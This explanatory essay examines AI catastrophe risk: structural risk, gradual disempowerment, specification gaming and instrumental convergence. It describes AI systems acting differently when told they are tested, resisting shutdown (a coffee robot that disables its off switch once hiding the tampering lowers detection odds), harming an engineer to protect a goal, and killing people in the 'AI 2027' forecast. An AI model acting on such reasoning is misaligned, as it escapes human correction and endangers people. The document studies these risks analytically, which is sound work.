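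Small changes in wording also affect models' answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence that told the model it was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success was the strongest influence on 17 of the models without that sentence, while civilian casualties were the strongest influence on 12 with it. Some models also recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), as cited by Jensen and colleagues.

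These experiments cannot be used to estimate the probability of nuclear war. But they give good reason to think that a model's advice in a crisis would depend on details that should not matter, and that a model that performs well in tests might not do so in real use.

### Whether capable models fail consistently

An unstable answer and a consistently wrong one are different kinds of failure. Many arguments about AI catastrophe concern systems that steadily pursue a goal their developers did not want. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the errors of more capable models look like that or are closer to random accidents. They used a standard statistical result,

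error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is how far the average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose demand for electricity will be 100 units. A program that always forecasts 110 has an average squared error of 100, all from bias. A program that forecasts 90 half the time and 110 half the time has the same average squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for the first program and 1 for the second.

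Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family the same questions many times, usually at least 30. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On every task, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even on a single question, the longer attempts were more incoherent than the shorter ones, with little difference in accuracy.

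Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall than smaller ones. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for before learning to pursue it reliably over many steps.

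Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, mistakes would be a larger share of the danger. The danger could still be large, because a rare random error, like a rare oversight by the fusion generator's inventors, becomes likely with enough repetition.

This conclusion calls for caution for several reasons. Error-incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise while the number of consistent errors stays the same or falls. The tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues say that bias could dominate where developers train a model towards a badly specified objective, which is the case that worries people who expect a misaligned AI. The models tested were also much less capable than those of late 2026, which can work on one task for a day or more.

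Bias is also an imperfect indicator of whether a system has goals. The forecasting program that always prints 110 is perfectly consistent but has no goal. An AI that deceived its operators only when it judged that they would not notice might succeed on some runs and fail on others, and the measure would count part of that inconsistency as variance. The results are therefore better evidence about how reliable models are than about what goals, if any, they have.

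### Why copies of one model fail together

Running a model several times and averaging its answers reduces scattered errors (variance) but not errors shared across runs (bias). In an experiment with o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, as theory predicts, while bias did not change. Averaging is also of little use to an agent whose actions can't be undone.

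Copies of a model have the same internal settings, so they tend to misjudge the same cases. League and Dawson compare relying on repeated runs to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong weight.

In a hypothetical example, a company uses three copies of a model to check for dangerous commands. All three miss the same 5 per cent of these commands because they share a blind spot, and each independently misses 5 per cent of the rest. Each copy therefore misses about 10 per cent overall. Three independent checkers with that miss rate would all miss about one dangerous command in a thousand, but the three copies would all miss about one in twenty. Adding a hundred more copies would hardly help, because they would have the same blind spot.

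A warning system could lose its independent checks in the same way. In 1979 and 1983, the radars did not share the fault that had caused the alarm. If one model interpreted both the satellite images and the radar signals, a single error might affect both, and their agreement would make a false alarm more convincing. Using a second model from another company for one of them should help, but perhaps less than expected, since Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models grow.

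Shared faults also affect many places at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The software was not a language model, but many organisations had installed identical copies with the same hidden defect, as could happen with a widely used AI. When copies are identical, a developer also needs to find and correct a fault only once. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many of the computers could no longer start normally to receive the correction, and technicians spent days repairing them by hand.

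## Harm from many systems acting together, with no one at fault

CrowdStrike's update contained a defect that better testing could have caught. But a catastrophe might also happen when every AI system does roughly what its owner wants and no particular failure explains the result. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that researchers were neglecting such cases. People who divide AI risks into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step before the harm, where someone abused a system or a system behaved in an unintended way, even though the causes often go back much further.

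### Structural risk

A *structural risk* is a risk of harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, and that correcting any one of them could not prevent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

One historical example is the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railway timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which pushed even those that mainly wanted to defend themselves towards war. The trains ran as intended, and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

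AI could put similar pressure on nuclear-armed states. Each relies on weapons that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on hidden submarines. If AI made those submarines easy to find, a state might fear losing them and attack first in a crisis, even if it had no wish to conquer anyone. AI might play no part in the fighting. The leaders who ordered the attack would still intend to kill people, so the war would be intentional even if its causes were structural.

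Correcting one actor may achieve little. In a hypothetical example, ten companies are racing to release a dangerous product, and competition gives each an independent 50 per cent chance of skipping an essential safety check. A disaster follows if any of them skips it. The chance of disaster is 99.9 per cent, and making one company perfectly careful lowers it only to 99.8 per cent. If a regulation reduced each company's chance of skipping the check to 5 per cent, the chance of disaster would fall to about 40 per cent.

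Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors', and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

This was not a structural risk by a strict test, because leaving the brake on would probably have prevented the crash. But other engineers under the same pressure might well have made the same choice. Structure is therefore easier to understand as a cause that can contribute to any accident or attack than as a third category alongside them, so there is no clear answer to what share of the total risk from AI is structural.

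### Processes that continue whoever carries them out

Some processes keep moving toward the same outcome even after one participant drops out. The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls these *robust agent-agnostic processes* in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), and gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person tries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who walks in front. Changing the whole group's mind may be an easier way to keep one friend away from the restaurant than persuading that friend alone.

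Critch's main example is a set of stories about a "production web". In the first, companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs. Those that automate less fall behind, so nearly all automate. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another and replace their remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that nobody can show in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

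In another version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, whereas in the first the companies stopped using banks. Regulators demand more detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract companies and grow richer, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. All three versions end the same way because competition keeps rewarding faster production.

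There are therefore two ways to intervene. One is to give each AI strong preferences against harming or sidelining people. The other is to reduce the competitive pressure, so that a company can keep people in charge without going out of business. Critch thinks both are valuable and probably necessary.

The stories still involve intentional action. An automated company that plans how to raise its output acts intentionally by the definition used here, and the loss of drinking water is a side effect. Some systems also don't work as their owners want. Critch supposes that training has left the companies with opaque objectives, and that their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people. The companies' facilities are also "well-defended", which suggests that something is protecting them against human interference.

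One reader objected that the stories assume very efficient markets. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. How quickly automated companies take over depends heavily on the size of their competitive advantage. Suppose fully automated companies start with 1 per cent of total output and grow by 30 per cent a year, while the rest grow by 5 per cent. The automated companies would produce half of everything after about 22 years. If they grew by only 10 per cent a year, it would take about 99 years, leaving far more time to respond.

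Another reader thought that the biggest problems involve AI systems with goals of their own, and that Critch's emphasis was therefore a distraction. Critch's argument does not rule out such problems. Competition could lead people to hand power to these systems, and would then partly explain a takeover.

### Starvation that nobody planned

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts imagined disasters that kill all or almost all humans into five categories, based on who, if anyone, intended to kill. Four cover killing intended by states, by other institutions, by individuals and by an AI. The fifth covers disasters in which nobody intended to kill.

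The story for the fifth category begins with chatbots handling business correspondence. Humanoid robots become common, many people see them as friends, and some countries give them legal rights. The robots take over almost all paid work and much of politics. Farming then becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Most people starve or die of other side effects of the machine economy, such as pollution that does not affect robots.

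Every step in the story requires something that may not happen.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Robots do almost all paid work soon after 2030 | Very rapid progress in robotics and enormous numbers of robots |
| Robots gain political power | Many countries let machines vote and hold office, and people become a minority of voters |
| People cannot pay for food | Few people own robots or other productive assets, and public benefits do not replace their wages |
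| Farming is abandoned worldwide | Profit decides how land is used almost everywhere, even as food runs out |
| Nobody feeds the hungry | Robots that had pledged their earnings to charity do not spend enough of them on food |
| Revolts fail | Machines can defeat the rebels and are willing to kill them |

The abandonment of farming is especially hard to explain. As food became scarce, its price would rise, and farming would become profitable again unless hungry people had almost nothing to spend. Governments also have reasons besides profit to protect their food supply. Every major country would have to abandon its farms, because a few that kept them could feed many survivors.

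The label "unintentional" also fits the last step poorly. When people try to regain control by force, the machines intentionally kill them "as pests". Critch and Tsimerman could reply that most people die of hunger, which nobody intended. But the killings also defeat an attempt that might have saved the farms, so intended harm may still affect the outcome.

Critch and Tsimerman classify wars the other way. If someone intends to kill only some people and almost everyone dies as a result, they count all the deaths as intentional. They compare this to the legal doctrine of *transferred intent*, under which someone who tries to kill one person but kills another can be guilty of murder. In their war story, states program drones to retaliate when an enemy crosses certain lines. Each retaliation sets off another until almost everyone is dead, although no state wanted human extinction.

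By the definition used here, if such a war killed people whom nobody targeted, their deaths would be side effects. The taxonomy instead sorts disasters by whether they start with an intention to kill, so its "intentional" category includes wars that got out of hand. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but the taxonomy does not show how many disasters require someone who wants to kill everybody. It also leaves out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, which might involve no killing.

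### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without dying. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, but it would lose that reason if machines could do everything that citizens do for the state.

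The change would happen in several areas at once. In the economy, people would lose their wages, then their part in decisions. In culture, AI would produce most of what people read and watch. In politics, an efficient bureaucracy run by AI would have little need for voters. Those who handed work to machines would outcompete those who resisted. Each change would make the others harder to reverse. Voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, for instance, but companies that profited from automation would lobby against it.

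Chin classifies this kind of risk as unintentional and involving many agents, and describes a scenario in which people who have lost their jobs cannot afford to survive. Much of the prevention would then have to happen outside the AI systems, by managing how society adopts them and meeting people's basic needs.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. Relying on an assistant is not harmful in itself, but it can leave people with false beliefs or with value judgements that are not really their own. If such teams still outperformed people working without AI, important work could drift away from human values even while people were doing some of it.

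The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out a weakness in the economic part of the argument. People who lost their wages could still own companies, and AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned money themselves, governments could tax more than half of it. Most people might become powerless, but the owners and officials at the top would not. The post's guess is that a future in which the technical problem of aligning AI is solved but everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

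One reply is that people can formally own something without controlling it. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how the government spends them. Similarly, a ministry's AI might serve the ministry's interests more faithfully than the minister's. But English kings seem to have lost their power more through open struggle than gradual drift. Charles I was executed after a civil war, and a revolution drove out James II. The example therefore gives only limited support to the idea that today's most powerful people would lose control without noticing.

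The disagreement also depends on what "aligned" means. An AI that does what its developer approves of might still help a company weaken everyone else's influence. If alignment means that AI protects humanity's long-term interests, gradual disempowerment is much less likely, but that standard is far more demanding.

### Damage that builds up

Smaller disruptions could instead weaken society over time until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this an *accumulative* risk and distinguishes it from a *decisive* one, in which an abrupt event ends or permanently damages humanity's future.

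Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has worn away trust in governments. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people are too divided to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

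Deliberate acts can therefore contribute to an accumulative catastrophe. Someone orchestrates the cyberattack, and other people have spread the propaganda on purpose. But the attackers need not want civilisation to end, and in a stronger society the same attack might have caused only a few weeks of disruption.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the rapid global effects of COVID-19 showed. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, because the world economy recovered from the pandemic. A permanent collapse would need something more, such as the loss of knowledge or resources that survivors could not replace.

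Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, similarly argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will interact to make the total much worse than the sum of its parts, and that the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. For example, a cyberattack on hospitals would do more damage if disinformation had already led people to distrust official advice.

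Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues a goal without limit. The argument is useful because it does not rely on a superintelligent machine taking over. But Bales aims to show that the scenario deserves study, not that it is likely, and deliberately leaves out ways AI might reduce the harms. For instance, if AI strengthened computer security more than it helped attackers, one of the interacting harms would shrink.

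### Whether people would notice and change course

Slow disasters give people time to react. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, lost jobs and lost trust lead to further losses, but hardly anyone organises to stop the process.

Such resistance has many precedents. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Skilled professionals may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. A loss of control in one country also might not happen in another with stronger protection for workers.

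These examples are stronger evidence that people resist than that their resistance works. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also thinks fear of advanced AI could cause a major social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". Conflict between people who depend on AI companies and people who have lost their livelihoods might slow automation, but it could also do serious harm.

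*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives different reasons for optimism. A fairly small number of people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the most important countries. If their AI advisers told them the truth, they would learn that they were about to lose power and would have strong reason to cooperate. Cooperation would also be easier to sustain because they would deal with one another repeatedly. Because the danger would develop slowly, people would understand it much better later than they do now and could use powerful AI to help them respond.

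Defenders of the argument reply that noticing the problem may not be enough. Suppose two rival organisations each ask an AI to make them as powerful as possible by the end of the week, but one adds that its human managers must remain in charge. If that condition slows it down, its rival wins, even though the managers on both sides understand what is happening. This reply is strongest when the loser disappears at once. If the slower organisation only earns a little less, it may survive long enough to negotiate common rules.

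People may also prefer not to know about the risks. The same forum post is skeptical of this case but presents the strongest version it can. In that scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. Many users choose AI systems that flatter them and play down future risks. They adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing and dismiss the minority who warn them. These conditions would make it much harder for a few well-informed leaders to coordinate.

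The objection is therefore a reason to lower the estimated risk, but not to zero. It is most convincing while people still have the jobs, votes and physical control that let them act on a warning. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose these kinds of influence, and Jedlička notes that they also expect security forces equipped with AI to suppress a revolt. If they are right, people who wait for clearer evidence could lose the ability to act on it.

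### Whether carrying on despite a warning is intentional

If people understood the danger and carried on, it would be misleading to call the result an accident. Suppose 100 companies learn that automating all their work will leave most people without an income, and each does it anyway to save money. Each company acts intentionally and foresees the harm, but none aims at it, because each would save just as much if its former workers found another source of income.

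The harm is therefore a side effect under the narrower definition of intent, although Sidgwick would have called it intended. A company that ignores a credible warning may still be reckless, and so may a government that could intervene but chooses not to.

Each company may be right that its own restraint would change nothing because the other 99 would continue, just as withdrawing one of two chatbots that gave the same dangerous answer would not have stopped an attack. But this does not excuse a company if they can make an agreement that would restrain all of them. Rejecting or sabotaging a workable agreement is a separate decision that could determine whether the harm happens.

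Such agreements are difficult but possible. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Montreal Protocol, in which countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The parties need a shared understanding of the problem, a way to check compliance and a credible punishment for cheating.

The choice also becomes harder as people grow more dependent on the systems. In one version of Critch's production web, people ask their governments to shut the automated companies down, but the governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them to survive. Officials who then let the companies continue would be doing so intentionally, but to avoid a war. They would have had better options years earlier, when fewer people depended on the companies, though the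 evidence of danger was weaker then.

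## Harm as a side effect of an AI pursuing another goal

In Critch's production web scenario, automated companies use up the world's drinking water while trying to produce more goods. A single AI system could do similar damage if its goal left out something people need. Some well-known critics reply that machines don't want anything, so they have no reason to turn against anyone. This reply conflates the claim that machines have no real mental states with the claim that they will have goals but no drive to dominate.

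### Machines without minds and machines without ambition

The philosopher John Searle made the first claim in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review essay published in The New York Review of Books on 9 October 2014. He wrote that superintelligent computers have, literally speaking, "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He relied on his 1980 "Chinese room" argument, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. People outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but nobody does. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

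He accepted that a conscious person could program robots to kill, but denied that computers could set out to kill people on their own. He argued that fear of a malicious superintelligence makes sense only if the malice is real. "Without consciousness," he wrote, "there is no possibility of its being real."

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) argues that a machine could have beliefs and motivation, since beliefs are a kind of information and motivation is a kind of feedback and control. But he sees no reason for a machine to want power. He thinks stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that people who crave power do so because of natural selection, and that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He repeated the argument in 2018 in Popular Science's *We’re told to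 fear robots*, where he compared the fear of a robot uprising to a fear that jets will start seizing cattle because they can outfly eagles.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019). They wrote that "intelligence per se does not generate the drive for domination". Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

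Either claim could be true without the other, because a machine might pursue power very effectively without being conscious, or be conscious and have no interest in power.

### Whether the desires have to be real

Even if Searle was right about consciousness, his conclusion about danger does not follow. In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström points out that Searle allowed that a computer might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a machine would contain structures that function like beliefs and desires, whether or not it felt anything. Häggström calls them "z-beliefs" and "z-desires", after the philosophical zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no inner experience.

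Chess programs already have something like learned goals. A program adjusts how it values positions by playing many fast games against itself. It may come to favour certain positions with both rooks on the same file, and then steer its games towards them, although no programmer told it to. A player can lose to this plan whether or not the program really wanted to win.

Bill Hibbard replied to the essay within weeks in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), and similarly argued that the danger of AI is in its behaviour. He pointed out that Google had gone to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe, and that nobody thought this was pointless just because the cars were unconscious.

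Searle could answer that he was only denying malice. In that case he may be right, but a machine could kill people without malice. His argument does bear on whether a machine could deserve blame. Häggström's reply, however, shows only that a machine's lack of consciousness doesn't protect us. It gives no reason to expect that a machine would form a harmful z-desire, and Pinker and LeCun doubt that one would.

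### What an incomplete objective does

Pinker and LeCun are probably right that intelligence does not bring a love of power with it. But the usual reply to them assumes only that a system is good at achieving its objective and that the objective leaves something out.

A hypothetical AI divides 100 units of water a day between a dam's turbines and a nearby town. If the turbines get *x* units, the electricity is worth 10√*x* and the town's water is worth 10√(100 − *x*). The square roots make the first units the most valuable, as they are when people are thirsty. These numbers are invented, but many others would give similar results.

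| What the AI maximises | Water to turbines | Water to town | Value of electricity | Value of town's water | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and the town's water, counted equally | 50 | 50 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| Electricity only, but it can divert at most 60 units | 60 | 40 | 77.5 | 63.2 | 140.7 |
| Electricity only | 100 | 0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Electricity, with the town's water counted at a tenth of its value | 99 | 1 | 99.5 | 10.0 | 109.5 |
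| Electricity only, with 30 units reserved for the town | 70 | 30 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 138.4 |

An AI that maximises electricity alone takes all the water. The last unit it takes adds only about 0.5 to the value of the electricity, while the town loses 10, but the objective does not include the town's loss. The AI is not hostile to the town. If the town had its own well, the AI would leave it alone, because the harm depends on the two uses competing for the same water and on the AI being able to move that water.

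The second row shows how testing can mislead developers. While the AI can divert only 60 units, pursuing its incomplete objective reduces the total value by less than 1 per cent. Its developers might reasonably conclude that the objective is fine. Without that limit, the same objective reduces the total by 29 per cent and leaves the town without water. Giving the town a small weight hardly helps, since it then gets only 1 unit. Reserving 30 units for the town works much better, but the developers have to know beforehand that the town matters, and they might still forget the fish.

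Developers have seen this pattern in real systems, though on a much smaller scale. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) uses the term *specification gaming* for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the result its designers intended. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the agent went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because circling earned more points.

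A healthcare case that came to light in 2019 shows that software can harm people without any intent, human or machine. The software predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how sick they were. Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals spent less on them, and the software rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

In another experiment that Hadshar describes, more capable agents with misspecified goals departed further from what their designers wanted than less capable ones did, sometimes suddenly. The water example would lead us to expect this. But Hadshar also notes that no known case of specification gaming had been catastrophic. For a system to do harm on that scale, its objective would have to look good enough for people to put the system in charge of something vital, but be badly wrong.

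### Whether anyone would build such a machine

Pinker thinks that combination is absurd. In the Popular Science article, he considers an AI that floods a town while keeping the water behind a dam at the right level, and one that turns the whole universe, including people's bodies, into paperclips. He calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they require humans clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. He says they also require an AI that can rearrange matter but cannot work out what people meant. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) still calls most such scenarios "preposterous", and his first example is the paperclips.

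Pinker's point about misunderstanding partly holds for today's systems. Developers train chatbots to work out what a user means, so a chatbot asked for more paperclips is unlikely to take the request as literally as the machine in the story does. But the water AI does not misunderstand anything. It could predict exactly how thirsty the town will be, and even that its developers would be horrified, and the same plan would still score highest. If, as Pinker argues, being smart is not the same as wanting something, then an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too.

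Whether people would be foolish enough to build such a system is harder to settle. In a public exchange with the computer scientist Stuart Russell after the 2019 article, LeCun said that building a superintelligent machine without safeguards in its objective would be like building a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid. He said Facebook had stopped choosing content to maximise clicks once the bad effects became clear. Russell argued that the same case supported his view, because competent people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users.

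Both readings are fair. Facebook's engineers did make the mistake, and they corrected it, partly because the damage built up over years and the software did nothing to stop them. People can also fix a fault like the healthcare system's once someone notices it. LeCun's confidence therefore depends on people still being able to correct such mistakes and having time to do so.

In 2015 Pinker was sure that engineers could add safeguards to AI step by step, with the same common sense that went into table saws, because progress was, he wrote, "hype-defyingly slow". Wentworth later used the table saw to argue that common sense would not be enough for powerful AI. Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) lists several occasions since 2015 when Pinker doubted that AI would improve much. In 2022, for example, he doubted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's simple arithmetic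 failures, but GPT-4 did. Fast progress removes one of Pinker's reasons for expecting safeguards to succeed, though it doesn't mean they will fail.

### Instrumental convergence

Whether people can correct a machine depends partly on whether it would resist. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that some things, such as resources and continued operation, are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would tend to pursue them. Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI poses an existential danger relies on a version of this idea. The idea is compatible with Pinker and LeCun's point about evolution, because a machine with no survival instinct could still resist being switched off if it worked out that this would prevent it from finishing its task.

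Russell gives the example of a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot scores 100 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and that there is a 2 per cent chance someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 98 if it leaves the switch alone and 100 if it can disable the switch without losing points. It therefore disables the switch, although its designers never gave it the goal of surviving.

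The result depends on tampering being less risky than leaving the switch alone. If tampering carries a 5 per cent chance that people will notice and stop the robot, the expected score falls to 95, and the robot does better to leave the switch alone. Zador made roughly this point when he replied to Russell that attacking humans would be risky because they would retaliate. But if the robot became better at hiding the tampering and the chance of being caught fell to 1 per cent, the expected score would rise to 99, and the robot would disable the switch even though its goal had not changed.

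Developers could also subtract 50 points for disabling the switch, which is the kind of safeguard LeCun had in mind. This works as long as the penalty covers everything the robot might do to stay on. If it covers tampering but not sending the person with the switch on a long errand, the robot's objective is again incomplete. The popular remedy of pulling the plug has the same problem. Pinker notes that an astronaut in *2001: A Space Odyssey* disables the computer HAL with a screwdriver, but Russell, in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, complains that people talk of switching superintelligent machines off "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility".

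LeCun also objected that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay switched on. That is right for tasks that end, but an AI whose job is to keep a power grid running or a company profitable never finishes, and people have good commercial reasons to give AI such jobs.

The claim that *most* goals favour staying on comes from counting possible outcomes. Suppose a machine could bring about ten outcomes, one if it is off and nine if it is on. If we pick one of these outcomes at random as its goal, there is a nine in ten chance that the machine has to stay on to reach it. The same reasoning applies to money and computing power, which also increase the number of outcomes a machine can reach. Formal proofs of power-seeking develop this idea with more realistic assumptions, and Hadshar counts them among the better evidence for power-seeking.

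But developers choose goals deliberately, and they try to train systems to accept being switched off. If that training works, we can infer very little about the resulting system from the counting argument. The argument also gives no reason to think that a machine would seek unlimited power, since a robot that needs one kitchen to make coffee may have no use for a second. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that whether extra resources or continued operation help a system depends on its objective and its constraints, and that a capable AI need not seek power at all.

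Other critics go further. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study how an agent with randomly chosen desires would act. He found that it would tend to protect its existing desires and keep more choices open for later, but not to pursue the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. He concluded that this gives at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence is likely to end in catastrophe. Arepo (2026), in the LessWrong post *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that people have used the term so loosely that it may not have predicted anything. Arepo thinks that, on the most charitable reading, it has been a poor guide to how AI systems behave.

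Arepo's objection to the slogan that every intelligent machine will seek power is fair, but it has less force against the coffee robot example, where the objective, the odds and the downsides are explicit and anyone can check the calculation. It is hard to know whether a real system is enough like the robot for the same reasoning to apply. In 2023 Hadshar found no public example of a misaligned AI seeking power, and the case for the risk rested mostly on strong conceptual arguments. AI agents have since attacked real software, as one did in the UK test of July 2026, but seeking power is only one possible explanation for an attack.

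### Intentional acts, unintended harm

The water AI acts intentionally, because it chooses its plan to produce more electricity, but it does not intend for the town to go thirsty. Its plan would work just as well if the town found water elsewhere, so the harm is a side effect. The harm the grid planner caused was also a side effect, even though the planner had the maintenance record when it sent the power.

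This refutes the idea that there is no danger without malice. But the AI is dangerous here because it is skilled at pursuing a goal, so the case does not show that a catastrophe could happen without any intentional act by the AI. A pump on a fixed timetable might also leave the town short of water, but it would not look for new supplies to divert or find a way round a valve someone had closed. Evidence that a system without goals could cause a catastrophe has to come from other cases, such as false alarms and runaway trading programs.

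An AI that causes harm as a side effect can also start to cause harm intentionally, without any change in its goal. If the town sent an engineer to close the sluice gates and the AI flooded the access tunnel to stop her, the harm would be a means to its goal, like the outage that the grid planner used to cut off its control room.

"AI 2027", a 2025 forecast by Alexander and others, includes both intended harm and harm that would be a side effect. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes and criticises the passage. For about three months, a superintelligent AI spreads its factories and solar panels around the human population. It then finds the remaining people too much of an impediment and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Any harm from the loss of land would be a side effect. The AI intends the killing, although nothing in the passage suggests that it hates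 anyone.

Whether the deaths in the paperclip story are a means or a side effect depends on who tells it. In Häggström's version, which follows Bostrom, the machine wipes out humanity because people would get in its way, so the deaths are a means to its goal. In Pinker's version, the machine uses human bodies as raw material. It needs the atoms and gains nothing from the deaths, so they are a side effect, though the distinction seems very slight when getting the atoms means taking people apart.

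### Models that play a harmful part

Everything so far has assumed a system with its own objective. Large language models are harder to describe, because their basic training teaches them to continue text of every kind, including text written by or about people with terrible aims. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. On this view, a chatbot that pleads not to be switched off is producing what such a character would probably say, and we need not suppose that it is afraid.

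They compare this to the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may answer every question consistently without having settled on an object, and if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. Similarly, there may be no single character behind a conversation, only a range of characters that would all have said the same things so far.

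Shanahan and colleagues discuss a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably put its own survival above the user's. Stories about machines that fight for survival are common, so the large amounts of human writing used to train a model will include many of them. LeCun and Zador name HAL and Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, as fictions that mislead the public. They may be right about the public, but a chatbot can also play the part of such a machine.

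A chatbot playing a character is mostly just unsettling as long as it only talks, but once it can send emails, move money or run code, the character's choices have real effects. Someone whom a chatbot tricks into transferring their savings loses the money even if the chatbot was only playing a swindler. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot playing a creature fighting for its survival could do at least as much harm as a person who really was under threat.

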